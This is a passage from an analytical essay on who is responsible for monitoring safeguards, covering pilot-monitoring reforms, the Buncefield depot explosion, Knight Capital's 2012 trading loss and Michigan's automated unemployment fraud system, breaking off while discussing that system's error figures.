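In a two-pilot cockpit, one pilot flies and the other supports, and they commonly swap roles on the next flight. For decades the supporting pilot was called the "pilot not flying". In its 1994 letter, the NTSB noted that airlines' procedures generally covered monitoring and challenging. However, Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes (2002) pointed out in *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety* that a typical list of this pilot's duties included the radio, the landing gear, the flaps and the flight log, but not monitoring. Both can be true, because a manual can prescribe particular cross-checks and still treat monitoring as something to fit in around other work.

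Sumwalt and Thomas were pilots at US Airways, which had just changed the title to "pilot monitoring" to describe what this pilot should be doing rather than what he or she was not doing. The airline also added a section on monitoring responsibility to its manual and changed several procedures. Crews were to brief an approach before starting down, when they had time, and both pilots were to watch the last 1,000 feet before the aircraft levelled off.

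The airline chose these periods partly because of a NASA study of 200 incident reports. About three-quarters of the monitoring errors in those reports occurred while the aircraft was climbing, descending or on approach, and 89% occurred while the pilots were also doing another task. Pilots choose whether to file such reports, so the percentages may not be typical, but the pattern matches what happened on Flight 401.

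The new manual made monitoring a primary responsibility of each pilot, which could have recreated the old problem of a shared duty. US Airways dealt with this by adding rules for handing the duty over. At least one pilot had to monitor actively at all times, and the two were not to concentrate on the same task. They could take turns in quiet periods, but each had to tell the other before relaxing. A pilot whose attention was needed elsewhere had to say that he or she would be "out of the loop".

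These rules matter more than the title. On Flight 401, the first officer was flying, so the captain would now be called the pilot monitoring, but he was bent over the same light. The title would have made a difference only if it had kept him out of the repair, and Eastern's training already required one pilot to monitor. US Airways added an obligation to speak up when monitoring lapses, so that the other pilot knows the responsibility has shifted.

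The FAA adopted the term soon afterwards. Its *AC 120-71A* (2003), a circular advising airlines on standard procedures, states that "pilot not flying misses the point" and prefers "pilot monitoring". The circular's replacement, *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), links monitoring standards to the growing use of automated systems. The FAA still listed that guidance as active in 2026.

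### What an observer saw in the cockpit

Accidents can't show how often pilots miss checks on flights that end safely, so someone has to observe ordinary flights from the cockpit. Ben Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 such flights at three airlines between 2005 and 2008. By then, many airlines had renamed the role and written down at least some of its duties. Berman recorded every deviation from the airline's procedures that he could see, however small. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, reported 899 deviations, about 15 per flight.

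| Kind of deviation | Number observed | Number corrected | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 391 | 22 | 6% |
| Operating the aircraft | 314 | 111 | 35% |
| Checklists | 194 | 28 | 14% |

The monitoring deviations included 211 callouts that pilots made late or left out and 113 required verifications that they skipped. In the other 67 cases, they were not keeping track of the aircraft's position or condition. Only one of the 113 skipped verifications was corrected, which is unsurprising because a skipped check usually goes unnoticed until there is an error it would have caught.

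About 140 of the 211 callouts were the one a pilot must make when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, just before an automatic chime sounds. Dismukes and Berman estimated that pilots missed this call or waited for the chime about a third of the time. The call is meant to be a check that does not depend on the automation, so waiting for the chime defeats the call's purpose. If somebody has set the wrong altitude, the chime may not sound when it should.

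Sumwalt and colleagues had told pilots that frequently missing this call could be a sign of poor monitoring. Dismukes and Berman were more sympathetic, because the pilot has only a few seconds to make the call and often has something else to watch. They doubted that telling pilots to try harder would change much, and suggested that airlines might do better to focus on keeping crews from setting the wrong altitude.

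In the 31 flights that the researchers examined in detail, 89% of the deviations had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. Less than a tenth put the aircraft into a state that the crew had to correct, such as a wrong speed or heading. The more worrying cases were 11 unstabilised approaches, in which the speed, thrust, descent path or configuration was outside the airline's limits as the aircraft neared the ground. Nine were still unstabilised at the final point where the rules required the crew to abandon the landing. One crew abandoned it. The other eight continued and stabilised before touchdown, one of them only 200 feet above the ground.

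Dismukes and Berman estimate that the overall rate of deviations was probably well under one per hundred opportunities. That is fair to the pilots, but an average over hundreds of small actions can hide a particular check that often fails, as the altitude call did. The counts are also uncertain. Berman was the only observer, so nobody could test whether a second person would have recorded the same things. He was sometimes too busy taking notes to see everything, and he could judge where pilots were looking only from the direction of their heads. The crews knew he was watching, which probably made them more careful.

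### Whether naming the role solved the problem

Dismukes and Berman had no comparable counts from before the change of title, so their figures cannot show whether it helped. The long fall in accident rates cannot show this either. According to the 1994 study, passenger deaths per million boardings on US airlines fell from 0.42 in 1970–78 to 0.18 in 1986–88, but this was before the new title and before crew resource management was compulsory. When Sumwalt and colleagues described US Airways' programme, the airline was still looking for a way to compare monitoring before and after it.

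The observations show that clearly assigning the monitoring role is not enough to make monitoring reliable. Captains who were monitoring pointed out 27.9% of first officers' deviations, while first officers in the same role pointed out only 12.1% of captains' deviations. The assignment can't explain this difference, because both had the same one. Rank is the obvious explanation, but captains also tend to have more experience, and Berman could not tell whether the first officers had failed to notice the deviations or had decided not to mention them. In 1994, the NTSB had described first officers' reluctance to speak up.

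Workload also made monitoring difficult. One procedure that Berman saw required the monitoring pilot to make every entry in the flight management computer, even during descent and approach, when that pilot was already busy. An airline can therefore name a monitor but assign that person so much other work that the duty exists mainly in name, like that of the lender's compliance officer.

Dismukes and Berman recommended training that explains why checks fail, more encouragement for first officers to challenge captains, and detailed feedback to pilots on their own monitoring. The last suggestion fits Cymek's results on individual feedback. They also proposed that the monitoring pilot call out the exact problem on an unstabilised approach, such as excess speed of twenty knots. A first officer may find it easier to state a number than to tell a captain that the approach is bad, and the flying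 pilot learns what to correct.

Their report opens with an accident in which assigning responsibility better would probably have made little difference. In August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Larnaca in Cyprus with its pressurisation system set to manual, apparently because maintenance staff had left it that way. The airline's procedures clearly required the pilots to check the setting and return it to automatic, but they missed it during their preparations and again on two checklists. When a warning sounded in the climb, they seem to have mistaken it for a different one, and they kept climbing until they passed out from lack of oxygen. The autopilot flew the aircraft for about three hours until the fuel ran out, and all 121 people on board died.

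## The Buncefield fuel depot explosion

Several companies had a part in keeping the fuel tanks from overflowing at the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, north-west of London. Early on Sunday 11 December 2005, a petrol tank there overflowed and the vapour exploded. People heard the explosion 200 kilometres away, and the fire spread to about 20 more tanks and burned for five days. The explosion injured 43 people but killed nobody, largely because the neighbouring industrial estate, where about 16,500 people worked, was almost empty at that hour.

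Most of the evidence comes from the High Court's *Colour Quest Ltd & Ors v Total Downstream UK Plc & Ors* (2009), a civil judgment on which company had to pay for the damage, and from the Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), which Britain's safety and environmental regulators published after the criminal trial.

### Two protections on one tank

Tank 912 held 6 million litres and had two protections against overfilling. The first was an automatic gauge, which measured the fuel level and displayed it on a screen in the control room. The gauge also triggered three alarms: one that the supervisors could set themselves, a "high" alarm and a "high-high" alarm. The second was an independent switch near the top of the tank. If the tank's floating lid rose that far, the switch was supposed to sound another alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

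All three of the gauge's alarms depended on its reading, so if the gauge stuck, they could not sound and the switch would be the only safeguard left.

### From the stuck gauge to the explosion

At about 6:50 pm on Saturday, petrol from the UKOP South pipeline began to flow into Tank 912. The night shift started ten minutes later. The delivery was 8,400 cubic metres and the tank had room for only 4,971 below its high alarm, so one of the two night supervisors would have to divert the flow to another tank before morning.

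Shortly after three o'clock, the gauge stuck. The screen kept showing a tank 96% full while petrol flowed in at about 550 cubic metres an hour. The level passed the high alarm at about 3.29 and the high-high alarm at about 3.34, but neither sounded. It then reached the independent switch, which did not operate.

The High Court put the start of the overflow at 5.20 and the Competent Authority put it at 5.37. The court put the size of the spill at about 300 tonnes, while the Competent Authority put it at over 250,000 litres, or roughly 185 tonnes. The pipeline would have delivered about the difference in the extra 17 minutes.

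As the petrol fell from the roof vents, it broke into droplets and evaporated, chilling the damp air until a white mist formed. A tanker driver reported the mist and a strong smell at 5.50, and one supervisor went out to look. At 5.53, the pipeline's controllers, who were at another site in Kingsbury, raised the flow to about 900 cubic metres an hour without telling the depot. At 5.59, the supervisor outside radioed that a tank seemed to have split. His colleague wrongly thought a different pipeline, the Finaline, was filling Tank 912, so he diverted the Finaline and the overflow continued. At 6.01, somebody pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour.

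### A gauge that stuck fourteen times

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank came back from maintenance on 31 August, or about once a week. Sometimes the supervisors freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. At other times they called Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that maintained the gauges. Motherwell's staff never found out why the gauge kept sticking and, according to the Competent Authority, did not realize they should investigate.

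The depot had an electronic defect log, but supervisors did not use it consistently, especially when they could clear a fault quickly. The log did not show the 14 episodes, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge was failing. Each shift saw an occasional nuisance, much as each of the lender's loan officers saw an occasional bad loan. Motherwell's staff were better placed to see the pattern because they knew how often the depot had called them out.

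Both sides in the civil case accepted the American Petroleum Institute's guidance as best practice. Under that guidance, if a gauge sticks during a delivery, staff must stop the flow until the gauge works or they have a manual procedure to replace it. At Buncefield, supervisors freed the gauge and carried on.

A serious warning had come in August 2003, when the gauge on another tank stuck while the same two supervisors were on duty. The fuel rose about four metres, past the high-high level, before the independent switch closed the valve. The site reported this to the head office of Total, the oil company that employed everyone at the depot, and named inadequate procedure as a factor. Total's own rules required a full review after a near miss, but the High Court found no sign that head office had responded.

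### What each company knew about the padlock

The independent switch on Tank 912, new in July 2004, had a test lever. Raising the lever triggered the alarm circuit, just as a rising lid would, and the tester was then supposed to return it to horizontal and padlock it there. Without the padlock, the lever could drop below horizontal, which disabled the switch. Someone could therefore test the switch, find that it worked, and leave it disabled.

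The lower position existed because the same model could also be installed to detect low fuel levels. Tank 912 did not need that function, so the design created a danger there without any benefit.

| Party | Part in the gauge | Part in the switch | Understanding of the padlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAV Engineering | None | Designed, made and supplied it | Did not tell customers that a design change had made the padlock critical |
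| Motherwell | Maintained it | Ordered, installed and tested it | Apparently thought it only prevented tampering |
| Staff at the depot | Read it, and freed it when it stuck | Relied on it to stop an overfill | Did not know the switch needed it |

Motherwell installed the switch without the padlock and last serviced it in November 2005. The Competent Authority criticised all three parties. TAV knew that its switches went to hazardous sites and should have given clear instructions. Motherwell's staff were experienced and should have asked. The depot should have overseen the order, the installation and the tests closely enough to understand its own equipment.

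Total's safety system required a formal review of the 2004 change to a new switch, but nobody carried it out. The review would have been a natural time to ask how the new switch differed from the old one and whether the testing procedure should change. The Competent Authority notes that investigators found the same failure to review a change after the 1998 gas explosion at Longford in Australia.

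The depot had a history of tolerating broken switches. Its managers knew by early April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but kept the tank in use until the replacement arrived three months later. Another busy petrol tank had operated without a working switch for at least nine months.

Two independent protections are much safer than one only if somebody repairs each promptly. With the switch disabled for weeks, Tank 912 had only one protection, which failed about once a week. The Competent Authority observed that each device's unreliability made the depot more dependent on the other, and that management never looked at the two together. The combined weakness was a latent failure that a large delivery exposed.

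### The control room

Supervisors could control the Finaline pipeline from their own room, but controllers elsewhere set the flow in the two UKOP pipelines. The supervisors could not see the monitoring system for those two pipelines, so they had no independent way to check whether fuel was flowing or how fast. To stop the flow in an emergency, they had to telephone another terminal or use a call point on the neighbouring site, unless an independent switch closed the valves. Their screen showed a red emergency stop button for the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it. Several supervisors did not know this, and Motherwell had never tested the button.

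Supervisors could fully view only one tank at a time on the gauge system's single screen. On the night of the explosion, the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four others.

The depot handled four times as much fuel as in the late 1960s, and much of the increase had come when the neighbouring Shell terminal closed in 2002. Its eight supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, usually five in a row, and with overtime sometimes worked 84 hours in seven days. They took breaks when they could. They resisted the appointment of another supervisor because they would have lost overtime pay. The operations manager had offered to resign shortly before the explosion because of the pressure.

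Supervisors tried to allow 15 unpaid minutes for the handover between shifts. The handover form covered only the Finaline pipeline, so they passed on information about the UKOP pipelines informally or not at all. The High Court concluded that the supervisor who diverted the wrong pipeline had probably misunderstood the arrangements all night. However, the evidence is incomplete because none of the supervisors testified, and entries made that evening recorded the correct pipeline.

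Many supervisors filled tanks until an alarm sounded. Records showed that tanks reached the high alarm on more than 20% of occasions, although the American Petroleum Institute's guidance warned against using such alarms to control routine filling. The depot had no proper written procedure for filling tanks. One of its few relevant instructions told staff that the independent switch prevented overfilling, which probably encouraged them to rely on it.

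### Who was in charge of the depot

Even after the explosion, the companies could not agree on who had been running the site. It belonged to Hertfordshire Oil Storage Limited (HOSL), a joint venture between Total and Chevron. HOSL had no employees, and its board met for two hours every six months. Total employed the terminal manager and the supervisors, and its head office wrote the safety rules.

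When people and businesses sued for damage, Total argued that HOSL was responsible for the supervisors, while HOSL and Chevron argued that Total was. According to the Judicial Communications Office's *Summary of Commercial Court judgment* (2009), the court looked at how the companies had actually run the depot because their many contracts did not settle the question. It found that Total controlled the filling of tanks, and that its head office had partly caused the explosion by failing to provide an adequate system for preventing overfills.

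In the criminal case, the regulators treated HOSL as the "operator" under Britain's major-hazard regulations, although the High Court had expressly left open who the operator was. The criminal court convicted HOSL of failing to take all the measures necessary to prevent a major accident. Total pleaded guilty to safety and pollution offences. The court also convicted Motherwell and TAV, but fined them only £1,000 each. The Competent Authority's list of Total's fines adds up to £2.6 million, whereas The Independent's *Buncefield blast companies sentenced to pay £9m* gives £3.6 million. The higher figure fits better with HSE's *Buncefield response*, which puts the five convicted companies' fines and costs at almost £10 million.

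These rulings settled who had to answer for the explosion, which Sommerville would call consequential responsibility. They do not establish that anyone had the job of checking whether the gauges and switches were reliable. Total's safety manual did require a list of safety-critical parts, but the site's staff had little guidance or help, and their list was too inaccurate to use. The terminal manager was supposed to assess the risks of tank filling but never did. Independent auditors checked whether the management systems existed but did not check whether anyone used them.

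The regulator may also have been slow. The JRC's *Highlights of our Buncefield Discussion* (2018), a set of tentative notes from a workshop, reports that the Health and Safety Executive had not finished assessing the depot's safety report more than two years after receiving it.

### Accidents at the boundary between controllers

In *Engineering a Safer World*, the engineer Nancy Leveson treats accidents as failures of control. She draws on the psychologist Jacques Leplat, who argued that accidents are especially likely where two controllers' areas of responsibility meet or overlap. A controller can be a person, a department or a machine. In a boundary area, two controllers look after neighbouring parts of a process, and it is often unclear who looks after the place where the parts join. In an overlap area, two controllers act on the same thing, and their decisions can conflict.

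Leplat's example of a boundary was between the furnace and transport departments of a steelworks, where a signal showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace. When the signal broke, each department waited for the other to repair it. Leveson also reports a suggestion that such problems get worse with more levels of management between the workers and their common manager.

The gauge and the switch at Buncefield were in a boundary area between the depot's staff, who used them, and Motherwell, which maintained them. Neither took responsibility for checking whether they were reliable. The steelworks departments had a common manager who could have ordered one of them to fix the signal. Total and Motherwell had no common manager, so only a contract could have divided the work. The Competent Authority found that they had no formal contract setting out what each expected of the other. An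 auditor had warned in 2004 that the people managing high-risk contractors needed suitable expertise, but the depot seems to have done little in response.

Kingsbury and the depot shared control of the level in Tank 912, because Kingsbury decided how fast petrol arrived and the depot decided where it went. Each could make a decision that was sensible on its own but dangerous in combination with the other's. For example, Kingsbury increased the flow at 5.53, which worsened an overflow that had already started.

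Leveson says that a controller needs a goal, a way to act, an accurate picture of the process, and a way to observe its state. The night supervisors had no written rule about how full a tank should be, little control over the UKOP pipelines, a mistaken idea of which pipeline was filling the tank, and a gauge that had stopped.

This account explains well how a joint task could be left undone even though each party did its own job. It is less useful for judging how much the boundary between the parties contributed, because most companies use contractors without having an explosion. Several of the depot's failures, such as the poor use of its own defect log, also had nothing to do with a boundary between parties.

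### Would a named monitor have prevented it?

The supervisors were responsible for watching the tank, since their main duty was to control and monitor the movement of fuel. Total and HOSL admitted that the supervisor on duty had been negligent in not noticing the stuck reading. But it was unclear who was responsible for checking that the instruments the supervisors relied on were working.

A rival explanation is that bad design and the pressure to keep fuel moving would have made monitoring fail, however clearly the companies had assigned it. This is convincing for the switch. A depot employee who reviewed the test results would have seen that the switch passed, and one who inspected the lever would have needed to know what its position meant. Making someone responsible for monitoring the switch would have helped only if it had led them to ask TAV how the switch worked.

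It is less convincing for the gauge, because anyone who counted the faults would have noticed the pattern within a few weeks, without special knowledge. A named monitor would therefore probably have discovered that the gauge was unreliable, but would still have needed the authority to take Tank 912 out of use or insist on a repair. Managers who had kept tanks in service without a working switch might well have refused, since storage space was scarce.

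Production pressure also does not fully explain what happened that night. Kingsbury began the delivery at about 500 cubic metres an hour, a rate that would have filled the tank's 4,971 cubic metres of free space in about ten hours, at roughly 4:45 a.m. Supervisors already kept a small alarm clock in the control room to track deliveries on the Finaline. Setting it for that time would have reminded them to divert the petrol at least half an hour before the tank overflowed, even with the gauge stuck. But a supervisor who thought the Finaline was filling the tank would have used the wrong flow rate, so a better handover might also have been necessary.

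The two main sources disagree about how easily supervisors could have planned for the UKOP deliveries. The Competent Authority thought this was difficult and sometimes nearly impossible, because flows changed without notice and tanks could fill and empty at the same time. The High Court thought supervisors should have been able to read the flow rates from the gauge system, and that avoiding the high alarm altogether should not have been difficult. According to the Competent Authority, the criminal judge said at sentencing that cost cutting had not been a major part of the prosecution's case, and attributed the failings more to slackness, inefficiency and complacency.

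Total argued that written procedures would have made no difference, because the supervisor knew his job and had just performed badly that night. The High Court rejected this, partly because Total had withdrawn the supervisors and several managers as witnesses, which allowed the judge to draw conclusions against it. Courts can properly decide lawsuits this way, but such conclusions are weaker evidence about causes than testimony from the people who were there. The near miss in 2003 is better evidence against Total's argument, since the same two supervisors had apparently waited for alarms then too.

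Better design could have made the depot depend less on people's vigilance. Later versions of the gauge system could sound an alarm when the reading stayed still while fuel was arriving. This would have exposed the fault during the two hours or more before the overflow. After the explosion, TAV added a pin to its switch that stopped the lever from dropping below the horizontal, so a tester who didn't know about the padlock could no longer disable the switch that way.

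## Knight Capital and the warning emails nobody had to read

The Buncefield supervisors got no alarm because the gauge that should have triggered it had stuck. At Knight Capital, a stockbroking firm in New Jersey, a computer system sent staff 97 emails about a fault before the stock market opened on 1 August 2012. Nobody acted on the emails, and in the first 45 minutes of trading Knight made millions of unintended trades that cost it more than $460 million.

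Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The loss nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013), and it later merged with Getco, a rival that had helped rescue it.

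Most of what is publicly known comes from a 2013 settlement order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight paid a $12 million penalty and neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

### How one server kept the old code

Knight's order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of the firm and split them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. A parent order for 1,000 shares might go out as ten child orders for 100 each. Something has to count the shares already bought so that the router stops at 1,000.

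An old SMARS function called Power Peg once relied on such a count. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the count earlier in the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete. The defect was a latent failure in Reason's sense. It did no harm for seven years because nothing activated the function.

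In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new SMARS code to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no marker on an order. A "yes" would start the new function on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server with the old code.

Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to review the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

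The SEC thought that "a simple double-check" could have averted the loss. That is probably right, but it depends on what the second person checked. In Specbranch's *The Knight Capital Disaster*, which retells insiders' accounts at second or third hand, the technician ran a script that skipped an unreachable server and still reported success. A colleague who read the same report would have been misled too, and only someone who inspected the servers directly would have found the old code. Specbranch's account is unverified and differs from the SEC's on basic facts, such as the number of servers, which it puts at ten.

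### Signals, alerts and owned alerts

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, SMARS began to process some of the new programme's orders for trading before the market opened at 9:30. These were separate from the orders that later caused the losses. Before the opening, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them.

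The word "warning", as applied to the emails, covers three things that an organisation has to arrange separately. A signal is any observable trace of a fault, such as a line in a log. An alert is a signal that somebody has set up to interrupt a person when a condition is met. An owned alert goes to a named person who has a duty to respond and the authority to stop the system.

| | What it requires | What Knight had on 1 August |
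|---|---|---|
| Signal | A visible trace of the fault | The 97 emails, and later the growing positions on a risk screen |
| Alert | A rule for when to interrupt somebody | Nothing that turned either signal into an alert |
| Owned alert | A named person who must respond and may stop the system | No clear guidance on when technology staff should disconnect a faulty system |

Of the five kinds of unclear duty, the emails fit the one where an organisation assigns a duty to nobody. The emails went to a group of people, but the SEC doesn't describe any duty that the group shared, so social loafing isn't needed to explain why nobody acted.

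Knight's main tool for monitoring risk, PMON, also depended on people watching it. It showed positions the firm had already taken but generated no automatic alerts about the firm's financial exposure. It did not display the limits either, so the person watching had to know them. When trading was heavy, it fell behind and became inaccurate.

### Forty-five minutes of trading

When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. From 212 parent orders, SMARS produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it held in the other 74. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the trading volume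 and the price moved by over 10%.

Almost as soon as the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held trades the firm's systems could not match to an unfilled order. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

Knight had no supervisory procedures for handling such an incident. Its technology team searched for the fault while SMARS kept trading, and in the process removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, because orders reaching those servers then activated Power Peg there too.

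The web engineer John Allspaw defended this decision in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on his blog, Kitchen Soap. He pointed out that engineers commonly respond to trouble by returning to the last version that worked. The emails named the old function, so they might have changed the minds of Knight's engineers, but nobody used them to diagnose the fault after the market opened either.

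Authority to stop a system is also less useful if people expect to be punished for using it. Allspaw (2019) compared Knight with the New York Stock Exchange, which halted trading for about three hours in July 2015 after finding a fault. Critics had condemned Knight for failing to stop, but after the exchange halted trading, *The New York Times* ran an opinion piece calling it "bumbling and irrelevant". The newspaper had turned down an article in which Allspaw and three colleagues argued that the halt was a success, partly because the exchange's president publicly took responsibility for the decision and praised the technical staff. The critics may have been different people in each case, but an engineer deciding whether to disconnect a system can reasonably fear both reactions.

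### What a reader could have done with the emails

In the SEC's view, Knight could have prevented the losses by routinely monitoring the emails. The first arrived 89 minutes before the market opened, which was probably enough time to copy the code to one more server and certainly enough to hold back the new programme's orders for the day.

Understanding the message would have been harder. "Power Peg disabled" sounds almost reassuring, because Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier. To recognise the danger, a reader would have had to know that the new programme reused Power Peg's flag and suspect that a server still had the old code. An engineer who had worked on the change might have realised this in minutes, but someone on a general support desk might never have done so.

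A reader of the emails who understood only part of the problem could have made it worse. If an engineer had connected the emails with the recent change and removed the new code from the other seven servers at 8:30, Power Peg would have been ready to run on all eight servers when the market opened, unless somebody also held back the flagged orders. It would have been safer to keep the new programme switched off until someone could explain the emails. This required much less technical knowledge, but the reader would have needed permission to delay a launch because of a message they did not understand.

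Allspaw asked whether the system had sent emails like these before, whether the people who received them trusted them, and whether they contained enough information to act on. The SEC did not answer these questions. If staff received dozens of harmless rejection messages every morning, it was reasonable to ignore them, and anyone paged with the same messages would soon have learned to ignore the pager.

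He also objects more broadly to reading the SEC's order as an explanation of the accident. The SEC compared Knight's conduct with its rules, and did not investigate why the staff's decisions made sense to them at the time. He regards statements about what people "could have" done as a distraction from that question. This is a good reason for caution about the 97 emails, because they seem much more damning to someone who already knows about the $460 million loss. But an organisation deciding what to change still has to ask which changes would have helped, and it can't answer that without counterfactuals.

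The hindsight objection is also weaker for some of Knight's other failings. A commenter on Kitchen Soap replied that, well before the accident, the SEC had required brokers to have risk controls, including capital limits, at the point where orders reach the market. Knight could have known it needed such limits without foreseeing a forgotten Power Peg server.

### Automatic limits instead of a named reader

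After the market opened, SMARS averaged about 1,500 trades a second. Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman's *Preventing Crashes* puts the loss at $10 million a minute. At that rate, the firm would still have lost $50 million if an alert person had taken five minutes to understand the problem and disconnect the router. This figure is rough, since the losses probably grew faster after the technology team removed the new code.

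The SEC described two kinds of automatic control that Knight lacked. One would have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. If set to block any excess, this control could have stopped the first order that Power Peg tried to overfill, without anyone needing to know what Power Peg was.

The other was a limit on the whole firm's financial exposure that would block new orders once exceeded. Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, or roughly $148 million per minute. If the limit had allowed $100 million of unwanted positions, SMARS would have reached it in about 40 seconds at that average pace, and Knight would have lost about $7 million if losses were proportional to positions. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading.

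Limits like these would very probably have worked better than assigning someone to read the emails. They act faster, and they respond to the size of the orders or positions, which is easier to interpret than an error message about an obsolete function. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

An automatic limit can still fail without anybody noticing. The count that once stopped Power Peg was one such limit, and Knight disabled it by accident in 2005. Knight also had a control that kept an order's price within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it did not apply to orders for the opening auction that Knight received before the opening, and these included the 212 parent orders. Like the independent switch at Buncefield, these protections existed but could not act when they were needed. Somebody therefore has to test the limits and check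 what they cover, especially after a software change. This is more manageable than watching a screen because nobody has to react within seconds.

Knight had assigned part of this work, but not clearly. Its written procedures made staff responsible for regularly reviewing the firm's controls, but those staff disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only confirm that they existed. An initial assessment had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Neither it nor the later reviews considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. This is better evidence of unclear responsibility than the emails, because it does not depend on anyone interpreting an obscure message under time pressure.

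Knight had also received an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when the market opened on Monday. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. A broader review might have led it to examine SMARS, although the two faults had little technically in common.

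### The market access rule, then and now

The SEC adopted *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), usually called the market access rule, nearly two years before Knight's loss. It requires brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to block mistaken or duplicate orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must also keep a written description of these controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

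The case against Knight was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012, after eight senior employees signed supporting ones. His certificate mistakenly stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and he did not notice. He and the eight employees believed that the firm was complying. The rule made a named person responsible for certifying compliance, but he depended on reviews that had never examined how the router could fail.

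The rule still applies, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, has added to it. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, the chief executive's certificate is based on periodic testing of the controls. The document also lists guidance on supervising algorithmic trading and a requirement that people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms register with FINRA.

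Setting the limits remains a problem. In FINRA's (2025) annual oversight report, published in December, examiners criticised some firms for unreasonable capital and credit limits, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*. ACA Group's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* adds that firms should match the limits to their business and document any changes they make during the trading day. If Knight had set a firm-wide limit of $3 billion, SMARS could still have traded for about 20 minutes at its average pace before reaching it.

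## Michigan's automated unemployment fraud decisions

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software that could accuse people of benefit fraud, rule against them and start collecting penalties, often without anyone on the staff examining the case. Knight Capital's staff soon knew that something was wrong because the firm was losing about $10 million a minute. The agency had no such losses to alert it, because wrong findings brought in money and the people they harmed were outside the agency. It let the software make these fraud findings until August 2015, and later reversed most of them.

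The software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), cost $44 million, according to FOX 17 (2015). Much of what is known about how it worked comes from a lawsuit that five former claimants brought against agency staff and three contractors, especially from the *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by Fast Enterprises LLC*, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan issued in December 2020. By then only two of the contractors were still defendants.

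### From a discrepancy to a garnished wage

MiDAS compared employers' wage records with benefit claims. When the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic notices and 14 if they used the post. If no answer arrived in time, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency.

Claimants who answered the multiple-choice questionnaire could still be found to have committed fraud. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no way of assessing. The agency's "logic trees" (fixed rules leading from each answer to an outcome) treated certain choices as intentional fraud, even if the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional.

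The software usually made its findings at night. It then issued two notices and a bill. The notices had the same title and form number but different contents, and the bill was for the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. The claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS demanded payment and intercepted tax refunds. If this did not cover the debt, the agency garnished the claimant's wages.

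One of the agency's rules could create a discrepancy where none existed. Employers often reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week. When the agency had no weekly breakdown, it spread the quarter's wages evenly across the weeks, a practice called income spreading. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 in each of its 13 weeks, including the eight in which she truthfully reported no earnings. Khadija Cole, one of the people who sued, received a notice that she had earned $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. The agency demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay $18,824 in penalties.

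Staff could do most of these steps themselves, but they used the same logic trees. It was hard to tell afterwards who had decided what. In Kristen Mendyk's case, an employee opened the files, but the word "batch", which marked an automatic step, appeared beside the findings. The batch steps took a few seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. A witness for the agency nevertheless gave the opinion that an examiner had made the findings.

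### What the 93% figure counts

Many accounts of MiDAS say that it was wrong 93% of the time. The figure comes from the agency's own review of some of the cases. Congressman Sander Levin had requested the review, which became public in December 2016 (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The Associated Press (2017) gave the exact counts. The agency finished a larger review in August 2017, which its parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, described in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

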